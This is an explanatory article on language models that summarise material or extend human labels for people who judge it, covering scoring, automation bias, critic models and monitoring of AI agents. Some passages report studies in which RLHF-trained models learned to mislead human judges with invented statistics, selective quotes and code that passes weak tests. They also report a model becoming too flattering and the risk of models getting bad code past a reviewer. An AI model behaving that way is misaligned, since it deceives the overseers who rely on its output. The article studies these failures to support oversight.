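# Using language models to extend human judgement: summaries for people who judge, and human labels applied to new cases

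## What does it mean to extend human judgement with a language model?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to written instructions. Organisations use language models to extend human judgement when they have more material to judge than their people can read. In some cases, the model summarises the material so that a person can judge it faster. In others, people judge part of the material and the model applies their categories or scores to the rest. Government departments, social scientists and AI companies use these methods.

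Suppose a ministry has asked the public about a planned change to water bills, and has received 50,000 free-text replies and has ten analysts. A real review of the British water sector drew more than 50,000 responses, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Analysing 30,000 responses and writing the report usually takes about 25 analysts three months, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*. At that rate of 400 replies per analyst per month, the ministry's ten analysts would need just over a year.

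If the ministry chooses to summarise, it might split the replies into 500 batches of 100 and have the model write half a page on each batch. Each analyst reads 50 of these summaries, perhaps opens some of the original replies, and decides which objections are serious and which the minister must answer. The analyst is the judge here, meaning the person whose decision or label the system should support. The analyst still makes every decision, but relies on text the model wrote, and may never learn of an objection the model leaves out. The method therefore needs faithful summaries, which add nothing false and keep the claims, limits and emphasis of their source.

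If the ministry extends labels instead, the analysts do their judging first. They read 1,000 replies, a hundred each, agree on a list of themes, and write a codebook with definitions, rules and examples for deciding when each label applies. In one entry, they might write that "cost to households" covers any worry about what people will pay, that complaints about dividends belong under "company profits", and that a reply about a doubled bill and a shareholder payout gets both labels. They then assign themes to the 1,000 replies, and each theme they assign is a human label. The codebook, often with a few labelled replies as examples, goes into the prompt, which is the written instructions the model receives with each new reply. The model assigns themes to the other 49,000 replies, and these are model labels. It can misapply a rule, or receive a kind of reply that was absent from the first 1,000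 and that no rule covers.

Labels and summaries also need different tests. A tester can count how often the model's labels match human labels. But two good summaries of the same batch may share almost no sentences, so the tester has to compare each summary with its source or find out whether people who read it judge better.

Working systems often mix the two. Consult, a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs a chain of prompts. DSIT's *Consult* (2025) describes how the model extracts themes from batches of replies, merges duplicates, rewords the themes neutrally and then assigns them to each reply. Officials can edit the results. The list of themes serves as a codebook, but a model drafted it, so how much human judgement the final step extends depends on how much work officials put into the list.

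### What the human in the loop does

"Human in the loop" can describe almost any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated process, so a ministry that promises one commits itself to very little unless it also says what the person will do.

The person may write the instructions, and so influence every case without seeing any of them. If the codebook draws the line between "cost to households" and "company profits" in the wrong place, the model will repeat the mistake thousands of times. The person may instead label examples, which makes them look at real replies and usually exposes rules that seemed clear on paper but are not.

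Analysts can also check the labels after the model has run. They can read each reply beside the model's label and confirm or change the label. At 15 seconds a reply, the ten analysts would get through 50,000 replies in about 21 hours each. But 15 seconds is too short to read a long letter, and confirming a label takes less effort than changing it. Checking a random sample takes far less time. If the analysts check 500 replies and find the wrong label on 50, they can estimate the error rate at about 10%, give or take three percentage points. About 5,000 of the other replies probably have wrong labels too, but the analysts won't know which ones.

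Finally, a person may use the model's output when making the decision, as when an official reads a summary before advising a minister. In principle, the output is one of several things the person considers.

A ministry can also use routing, which sends some cases to people and leaves the rest to the model, usually according to the model's confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the term "hybridization" for combining the ratings of people and models that work separately. It distinguishes this from "rater assistance", in which a person does the rating with a model's help. The distinction matters because people can be swayed by the model's answer only if they see it.

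### Scoring a model against people

To check how well the model follows the codebook, the analysts hold back some of the replies they have labelled, have the model label them too, and compare the results. The human labels serve as reference labels, the standard against which other labels are scored. Often several experts agree on each reference label, but DSIT used the answers of a single senior adviser. It scored both the model and two other policy advisers against those answers, which is a sensible precaution because a model's score means little unless we know how people score on the same test.

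A reference label is also a judgement, made with more care. AI researchers often call such labels "golden labels" or "ground truth", which suggests that they are known to be correct. But McHugh, in *Interrater reliability* (2012), quotes the statistician Jacob Cohen's remark that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

When a reply can carry several themes, the usual score is F1. Say the model gives a reply themes A and B, and the reference labels are A, B and C. Precision is the share of the model's themes that are also in the reference: two out of two, or 1. Recall is the share of the reference themes that the model found: two out of three. F1 combines them:

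F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 2/3 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

F1 gives partial credit for the themes that match and lowers the score for themes wrongly added or missed. A test that accepted only exact matches would count the model's labels for this reply as a failure, although the model got most of it right. An ordinary average of precision and recall would give too high a score to a model that applies every theme. If the codebook has 20 themes and the model gives all 20 to this reply, recall is 1 and precision is 0.15, so their average is 0.58, while F1 is 0.26.

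F1 stays the same if the model's labels and the person's are swapped, so it can also measure how well two analysts agree. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the model adds too many labels or misses too many, so careful evaluators report precision and recall separately. If evaluators pool all the labels into one calculation, the common themes dominate the score, and a model can score well while failing on a theme that appears in one reply out of a hundred.

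Rare labels are an even bigger problem for raw agreement, the percentage of cases on which two labellers agree. Suppose an analyst and the model each mark which of the same 1,000 replies mention flood risk.

| | Model: flood risk | Model: no flood risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst: flood risk** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Analyst: no flood risk** | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

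The analyst and the model agree on 920 replies, or 92%. But the analyst labelled 50 replies as being about flood risk, and the model labelled only ten of those, along with 40 that the analyst did not. Nearly all the agreement comes from replies that neither of them labelled. A model that never used the label would agree with the analyst on 95% of replies.

Cohen devised his kappa statistic to correct for this sort of agreement. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

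kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The analyst and the model each use the label on 5% of replies. If they chose those replies at random, both would use the label on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of replies and both would leave it off 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model that never uses the label gets 0. If both used the label on half of the replies, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

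On a common scale, kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. McHugh finds this too generous and would put little confidence in anything below 0.60. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement assumes that both labellers guess on every case, independently and at their usual rates, which careful people do not do. When an answer is very rare, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), for example, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item but a kappa of 0.027, calculated with a version of the statistic for more than two raters. McHugh advises calculating both percent agreement and kappa. For a rare label, the four cells of the table are more informative than either.

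### Anchoring, over-reliance and under-reliance

All these scores assume that the person labelled the cases independently. If analysts see the model's label before they decide, it may pull their own labels towards it. This effect, called anchoring, can occur even when people believe they are judging afresh, and it makes agreement look better than it is. Blind evaluation prevents this because the people who supply the human labels have not seen the model's output.

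Anchoring towards a correct label does no harm to the case at hand. Anchoring is harmful when it leads to over-reliance, which means following the model where it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. The opposite, under-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring the model where it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. An analyst who distrusts the model may still accept its labels when it is late and there are 300 replies left to go through.

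Over-reliance on a model is easy to miss because it can still improve accuracy. Suppose an analyst working alone labels 80 of 100 replies correctly, the model labels 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. An analyst who accepts every model label will now score 90. But the analyst alone would have got eight of the model's ten mistakes right, so someone who knew exactly when to follow the model would have scored 98. To detect this loss, an evaluator needs to know how people label replies without the model, either from a separate group or from answers they give before seeing its output.

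Engineers and psychologists had studied these errors for decades before language models, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) called relying too much on automation misuse and relying too little on it disuse, and traced disuse largely to false alarms, which lead people to ignore a system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

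The term "automation bias" comes from the same period. The psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, used it for errors people make when they rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which they follow the aid without checking or despite contrary evidence. In one of her experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights with 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had a monitoring aid, and they knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. The aid failed to flag six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which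 students followed an average of 3.92 times. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better than those without it.

Both kinds of error carry over to language models. A reader who never learns of an objection because the summary left it out has made an omission error, and an analyst who confirms a wrong theme has made a commission error. Checking is harder than it was in the simulator, because Skitka's students only had to glance at a gauge, while someone reading a summary has to go back to the text it was supposed to save them from reading. This is worrying because Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier evidence that undue trust increases as verification gets harder. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a model's output can also be partly right, which makes it unclear what "following" it means.

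### Why AI developers care

The companies that build language models also depend on human judgement. In a common form of training, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. Developers also use human ratings to test whether a finished model is accurate and safe. Jain and colleagues explain that training can reward misleading or flattering answers if the raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

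Such mistakes become more likely as models take on harder work. The ministry could read all its replies if it had a year, but a developer whose model produces a long technical argument may have no rater who could judge it reliably, however long they had. Jain and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for attempts to solve this problem by using AI to help people supervise AI, including systems that outperform human experts.

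Developers then need reference labels to find out whether the help works, and these are scarce for the same reason. Jain and colleagues had their raters check single sentences from a model's answers instead of whole answers, because good reference labels were easier to collect for sentences. Without trustworthy labels to compare against, developers cannot calculate an F1 score or a kappa, or tell over-reliance from well-placed reliance.

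## How can summaries let people judge work they have not read?

The ministry's 500 half-page summaries still fill 250 pages. The analysts could have the model summarise those summaries ten at a time, and repeat this until one short report covers all 50,000 replies. They could then check the report against the summaries it was made from, without reading the replies. Researchers at OpenAI tried this method on whole books in 2021.

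### Summarising a book in layers

The people OpenAI paid to summarise books needed more than 12 hours on average to read one and over an hour to write the summary. A developer can't collect the many thousands of human examples and ratings that training needs when each one takes that long. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) therefore split the job into pieces that a person could do or judge in minutes.

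A program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each passage is roughly 450 words, and an average book yields about 200 of them. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarises each group, which leaves about 20 summaries. Further rounds combine up to eight summaries at a time until one is left, usually after four rounds in all. The model also receives summaries of what came before, because a page from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone.

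In training, the model first learned to imitate summaries written by labellers. It then wrote several summaries of the same text, and labellers picked the better one of each pair based on coverage, accuracy and coherence. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which summary a labeller would prefer. They then adjusted the first model so that its summaries scored higher with the reward model. Training on people's ratings in this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

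Above the lowest level, labellers judged each summary against the dozen earlier summaries it condensed, without consulting the book. A set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimate that each example would have taken over 50 times as long if people had read whole books. At that rate, the effort that could produce 100,000 examples and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books.

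People still had to read the books to judge whether the finished summaries were good. For *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers took 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training, and had two labellers read each one and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored a 6 about 5% of the time and a 5 about 15% of the time. A 6 is close to the average score for a human summary, but most of the model's summaries scored well below that.

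The full-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps had. A labeller who compared one summary with its input saw only the mistakes made in that step, while someone who had read the book saw the combined mistakes of every step. If each of four rounds of summarizing kept 90% of what mattered in its input, each round would seem fairly good on its own, but the final summary would keep only about 66% of what mattered in the book.

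### How a detail disappears

Suppose two in every hundred of the ministry's replies come from people who have kidney dialysis at home. The treatment uses a lot of water, so they cannot cut back when the price goes up. Three of the batches look like this:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies on household cost** | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| **Replies on dividends** | 30 | 10 | 20 |
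| **Replies on leaks** | 8 | 33 | 8 |
| **Replies on home dialysis** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Batch summary** | Most people fear higher bills. Many object to dividends. | Most people fear higher bills. Many complain about leaks. | Most people fear higher bills. Some object to dividends. |

The model then summarises the three summaries: "People mainly fear higher bills, and also object to dividends and leaks." An analyst who compares this sentence with the bottom row of the table will find nothing to correct. But if the pattern holds in all 500 batches, 1,000 people have raised the same objection and the minister will never hear of it. Nobody can restore it at the upper levels, because the text there no longer contains it.

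Wu and colleagues describe the same weakness in summaries of novels. Small signs of love or resentment may build into a main theme over a whole book, but each is too minor to include in a chapter summary. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, left out his presidency.

Splitting the text can also produce false statements. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A reader who doubts such a statement can trace it back through the tree of summaries to the original page. Wu and colleagues count this among the advantages of their method.

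To find omissions, the analysts have to start from the replies, because an omission leaves no statement in the summary to trace back. They pick a batch at random and read all of it before looking at the summary. In the example, any batch would reveal the dialysis patients. Rare objections are much harder to catch this way. If only five of the 50,000 replies report a contaminated reservoir, a random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

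The analysts can lose less information if they tell the model from the start what they need to know. Wu and colleagues tried this with questions about books and film scripts. In a small test, the final summaries contained correct answers to 10 of 100 questions. This rose to 29 when the researchers included the question in the instructions at every level. But they had to rerun the whole tree of summaries for each question, and analysts can only ask about problems they have already thought of.

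### Models that point out flaws

OpenAI next had a model look for the faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human examples to summarise a particular aspect of a text and to write critiques, short comments that each name a fault in a summary. For example, one critique of a summary of a story's setting pointed out that the setting was a video game.

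In one experiment, labellers listed as many faults as they could find in summaries of texts that were new to them. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a language model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Those with critiques found about 50% more faults and took little extra time. They found faults in 78% of the summaries that the model had written, compared with 54% for labellers working alone.

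A longer list of faults might just contain more false ones. To test this, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers with critiques found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers without them. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' complaints valid and 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the critiques had not made labellers much less careful.

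Most of the model's critiques concerned something the summary had left out, a kind of fault that readers cannot trace. But this model had the text that was summarized. High up in a tree of summaries, a critic that receives only lower summaries would be no more likely than the analyst to notice the dialysis patients. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models were better at distinguishing flawed answers from good ones than at explaining the flaws, and larger models did not clearly close the gap.

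McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They used RLHF to train a critic called CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. To get reference labels, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

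CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, which were usually easier for people to spot.

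McAleese and colleagues also had reviewers work with CriticGPT. These reviewers wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of people alone. These results are probably due to the set-up, in which reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept or deleted these comments but less often added their own, so they could remove the model's mistakes but seldom supplied what it had missed.

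In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported one, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and because a critique may sway the person who reads it.

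A stricter test is whether critiques help people tell working code from broken code. Jan Leike, a co-author of CriticGPT, described an experiment that tested this in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People looked at programs that had passed or failed a set of automatic tests, and had to say which were faulty without running them. They did better on average with CriticGPT, but the difference was within the margin of error.

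OpenAI has since made critics part of its everyday work. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue for automated code review because AI systems now write more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's own code and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. ZenML, a software vendor, adds in its summary *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, and that OpenAI favoured precision over recall so that false alarms would not make developers lose trust in the reviewer.

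These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. A reviewer tuned for precision will miss more of them. Trębacz names two new risks: that developers will rely on the reviewer too much, and that models will learn to get bad code past it.

### Can training on ratings produce a model that persuades?

If RLHF rewards answers that only look good, as Jain and colleagues warn, a model may become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and people who judge its work will believe it has improved.

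Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people when nobody intends it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice; in the other, a model wrote short programs. The researchers trained the models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, they used two reward models, one built from chatbot users' preferences and the other from people's ratings of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people who check programs tend to try only a few simple cases.

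They then recruited 35 experienced readers and ten student programmers to judge the models' work from before and after training. The readers could see the story and had three minutes per answer, and the programmers had ten minutes per program. Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
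|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and it contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones still passed the simple tests the students wrote. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may not notice such a change, because the answers can mislead them too.

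In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a more ordinary cause for much of this. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software had cut them to 482. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer. The reward models had not received the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can only increase its reward by becoming more convincing.

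When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model still did not lose accuracy as its reward rose, which suggests that the original result was fragile. However, they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming result is therefore unresolved, though the software had also cut short roughly 30% of the problem descriptions in that set-up.

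*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They point out that popular training software often shortens long texts, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters have no time to check a long source.

This second point matters most for summaries. An analyst who approves a report on 50,000 replies without reading any of them is much like a reward model that scores an argument about a story it never received. Chandna and colleagues regard this as a bug, but it is a normal working condition for people who depend on summaries. The labellers in the book experiment were better off, because they could at least compare each summary with the text it directly summarised. Trębacz found that OpenAI's code reviewer also did much better when it could search all the code than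 when it saw only the proposed change.

Chandna and colleagues accept that AI products have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on user feedback, which differs from training on paid labellers' ratings. Flattery is a related problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

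Developers can also train a model to be easy to check. In his talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment with school maths problems. The researchers trained one model to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, another to write wrong solutions that it would accept, and the checker to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people's accuracy fell. Training a model to be easy to check limited its ability, which fell well short of what Leike thought it could have reached.

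### Reviewing what AI systems do

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so Wu and colleagues had to split each book into parts. Llama 3.1, the 2024 model that Chandna and colleagues used, can take in 128,000 tokens, about the length of one of those books. Developers now use layers of summaries for much larger bodies of text, including the records of what AI systems do for their users.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looks for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Claude first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. It then summarises many of these summaries, usually all from one user, in a report that rates the possible harm and cites the interactions behind it.

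The reports can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Telling the two apart requires looking at many requests together. The lower summaries must keep the details needed for this, so the instructions require each one to record the user's intent and any real-world effects. The instructions also list kinds of harm and tell the model to flag other clearly harmful uses. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover.

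Anthropic's reviewers read the report first. If they agree that it points to misuse, they look at the interactions it cites to check whether it has any basis, and at a random sample of others to check whether the cited ones are typical.

To test the lower level, staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. Allowing for minor faults, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. The evidence for the reports is weaker. Sumers and colleagues scored the harm ratings against the conclusions of reviewers who had already read the reports, so anchoring may have raised the agreement. Reviewers also read the originals only when a report looked suspicious, so they were unlikely to discover misuse that was not apparent from the summaries.

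Some newer tools make the original record easier to reach. *Hodoscope* (2026) helps people look for misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. A model summarises each action by its general purpose, such as searching for a function's definition, and the program groups actions with similar purposes. The summaries affect only the grouping, so a bad one may put an action in the wrong group but does not remove it, and the reviewer can still open the original data. *DiLLS* (2026), a tool for finding faults in teams of agents, lets developers move between summaries of the overall plan, the actions that serve each goal, and routine operations.

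Privacy can limit how much detail a reader may see. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* describes a feature that groups a sample of Claude sessions by type of work and lets the reader open a one-paragraph summary of each session. Sessions on restricted topics, including personal conversations, count towards the totals but have no summaries, so the reader cannot check how Claude classified them. In a separate pilot, Anthropic gave outside partners grouped results from conversations held in April and May 2026, and its staff read the output for every group before release.

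These tools all depend on what the first summary keeps. *How summarization loses safety signal depends on the model*, a study posted on an online forum, tests whether a model asked only to summarise a cheerful status report keeps the one worrying fact in it. In one of the six reports, a database has moved successfully to a new machine, but the nightly backup still copies the old one, so the current data is unprotected. A model given only the line about the backup classifies it as urgent. As the title indicates, how such warnings get lost differs between models, so a team that switches to a new model needs to run the test again.

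## What do model-written summaries leave out or change?

A summary can be unfaithful to its source in four ways. It can leave out a warning, add something the source never mentioned, state a claim more broadly than the source does, or change the tone or emphasis. Suppose a water company sends the ministry this reply: "In our trial in one town last summer, homes with smart meters used 8% less water than homes without them. Most residents liked the meters. Nine households with a disabled member told us they had cut back on washing."

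| Fault | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| **Invented content** | A smart meter trial in one town last summer cut water use by 8% and halved the number of burst mains. |
| **Omission** | In a trial in one town last summer, homes with smart meters used 8% less water, and most residents liked them. |
| **Overgeneralisation** | Smart meters cut household water use by 8%. |
| **Changed tone or emphasis** | A smart meter trial forced disabled residents to cut back on washing and saved just 8% of water. |

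An analyst who sees only the summary might catch the invented content, because household meters cannot stop mains from bursting. The overgeneralised version may look suspicious because it gives no place or date, but the company could have written it that way. The other two look like good summaries.

If the analyst also has the reply, they can easily check the invented claim by searching it for "burst mains", which doesn't appear. The omission is harder to spot because the analyst also has to decide what mattered in the reply.

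### Omissions in medical summaries

Some of the best evidence on omissions comes from hospitals, where doctors can compare a summary with the patient's notes. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. Another described a heart valve condition as moderate when it was listed as severe in the notes.

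The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens, so the model never received some of the notes. The tool also used the same prompt everywhere, although emergency doctors and family doctors need different details. Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions. The physicians' comments probably understate the problem, because physicians could report an omission only if they already knew the missing fact or found it in the notes.

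*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for omissions. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes would be covered by a doctor's own summary. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 sentences it ranks highest for inclusion, and a language model checks which of them the summary fails to cover. Two doctors then reviewed the ten highest-ranked missing sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On average, at least one doctor judged 5.6 of the ten to be clinically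 important omissions. When a language model ranked the sentences by importance instead, the average was 3.3.

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so these counts depend on what the doctors think matters. Even deciding whether a summary covers a given sentence takes judgement. When two doctors judged this for 300 sentences, their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.65.

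### Claims that become broader or more certain

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They coded a text as "generalised" if its conclusions did at least one of these things:

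- described a whole category without saying how many or which members the study covered, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people in the study
- recommended an action, for example that doctors should consider a Mediterranean diet

They compared the texts using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For full articles, which they tested on GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds were 6.72 times as high in the summaries as in the originals. Medical experts had also summarised the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and the odds for the models' summaries were 4.85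 times those for the experts' summaries.

The paper's abstract describes this last result as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. If 20% of the expert summaries had a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 would give odds of 1.21, or 55% of the model-written summaries, which is a large increase but less than threefold.

Results varied widely between models. On abstracts, the odds were 39 times those of the originals for Llama 3.3 70B and nine times for ChatGPT-4o. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

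Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made them more likely to overgeneralise, raising the odds by a factor of 1.90. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek's summaries of 100 medical abstracts included 26 more generalised texts than the abstracts themselves, and with the accuracy prompt they included 67 more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test this explanation.

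Their coding records how a conclusion is phrased, not whether the evidence supports it. It counts both changing "was associated" to "is associated" and turning a result into medical advice, though the second is far more likely to harm a patient. The study therefore shows how often models remove limits from a claim, but not how often this would mislead a reader. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because models seem to interpret statements about whole categories more broadly than their authors may intend.

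Later models also often express more or less certainty than the source when they rewrite a text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when models rewrote sentences from scientific papers as news, certainty changed in 46% of cases for GPT-5.4, 56% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Journalists changed it in 24% of cases when reporting the same findings, although they wrote under different conditions.

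Belem and colleagues also had five smaller or older models summarise, paraphrase and simplify whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and raised it three to eleven times as often as they lowered it. This evidence is weaker because a language model judged the changes, and the researchers had checked its judgements against people's only for single sentences.

Repeated rewriting can make claims sound even more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. Each claim in the ministry's layered summaries also goes through several rounds, so a "may" in a reply could easily become a "will" in the final report.

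### Tone, framing and emphasis

A summary can get every fact right and still give a different impression from the original. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on a clinical trial of software that writes notes from conversations with patients. One doctor in the trial said the software had "emphasised the more minor problems" when a consultation covered several.

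Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, proposed two measures for this kind of change. They tried them on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. The first is the share of summaries whose tone differs from that of the source:

tone-change rate = (1/n) × Σ I(tone of source ≠ tone of summary)

Here n is the number of summaries, and I is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o-mini classified each text as positive, negative or neutral. The tone changed in 21.86% of cases on average, mostly to or from neutral, and complete reversals were rare.

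The second measure looks for summaries that give too much weight to the opening. The researchers split each source into three equal parts and had a program score how similar in meaning the summary was to each part:

opening-bias rate = (1/n) × Σ I(similarity to beginning > similarity to middle + 0.05)

This was true of 5.94% of summaries. But an opening often contains the main point, especially in news, and a good summary would then resemble the opening most.

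The tone measure is debatable too. In one example from the paper, a customer lists what they like about a tablet, then complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and says they are returning it. The classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative, although a negative summary seems fair. Alessa and colleagues tested only small or old models: GPT-3.5, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini changed the tone of 34.5% of Amazon reviews, over twice the rate of any other model, which raised the average considerably. Alessa and colleagues assumed that such changes affect readers' decisions but did not test this on people.

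Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied framing, the selection and wording of facts so that one interpretation stands out. In one example, a person summarising an article reported a study's finding that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article called this "a growing scandal".

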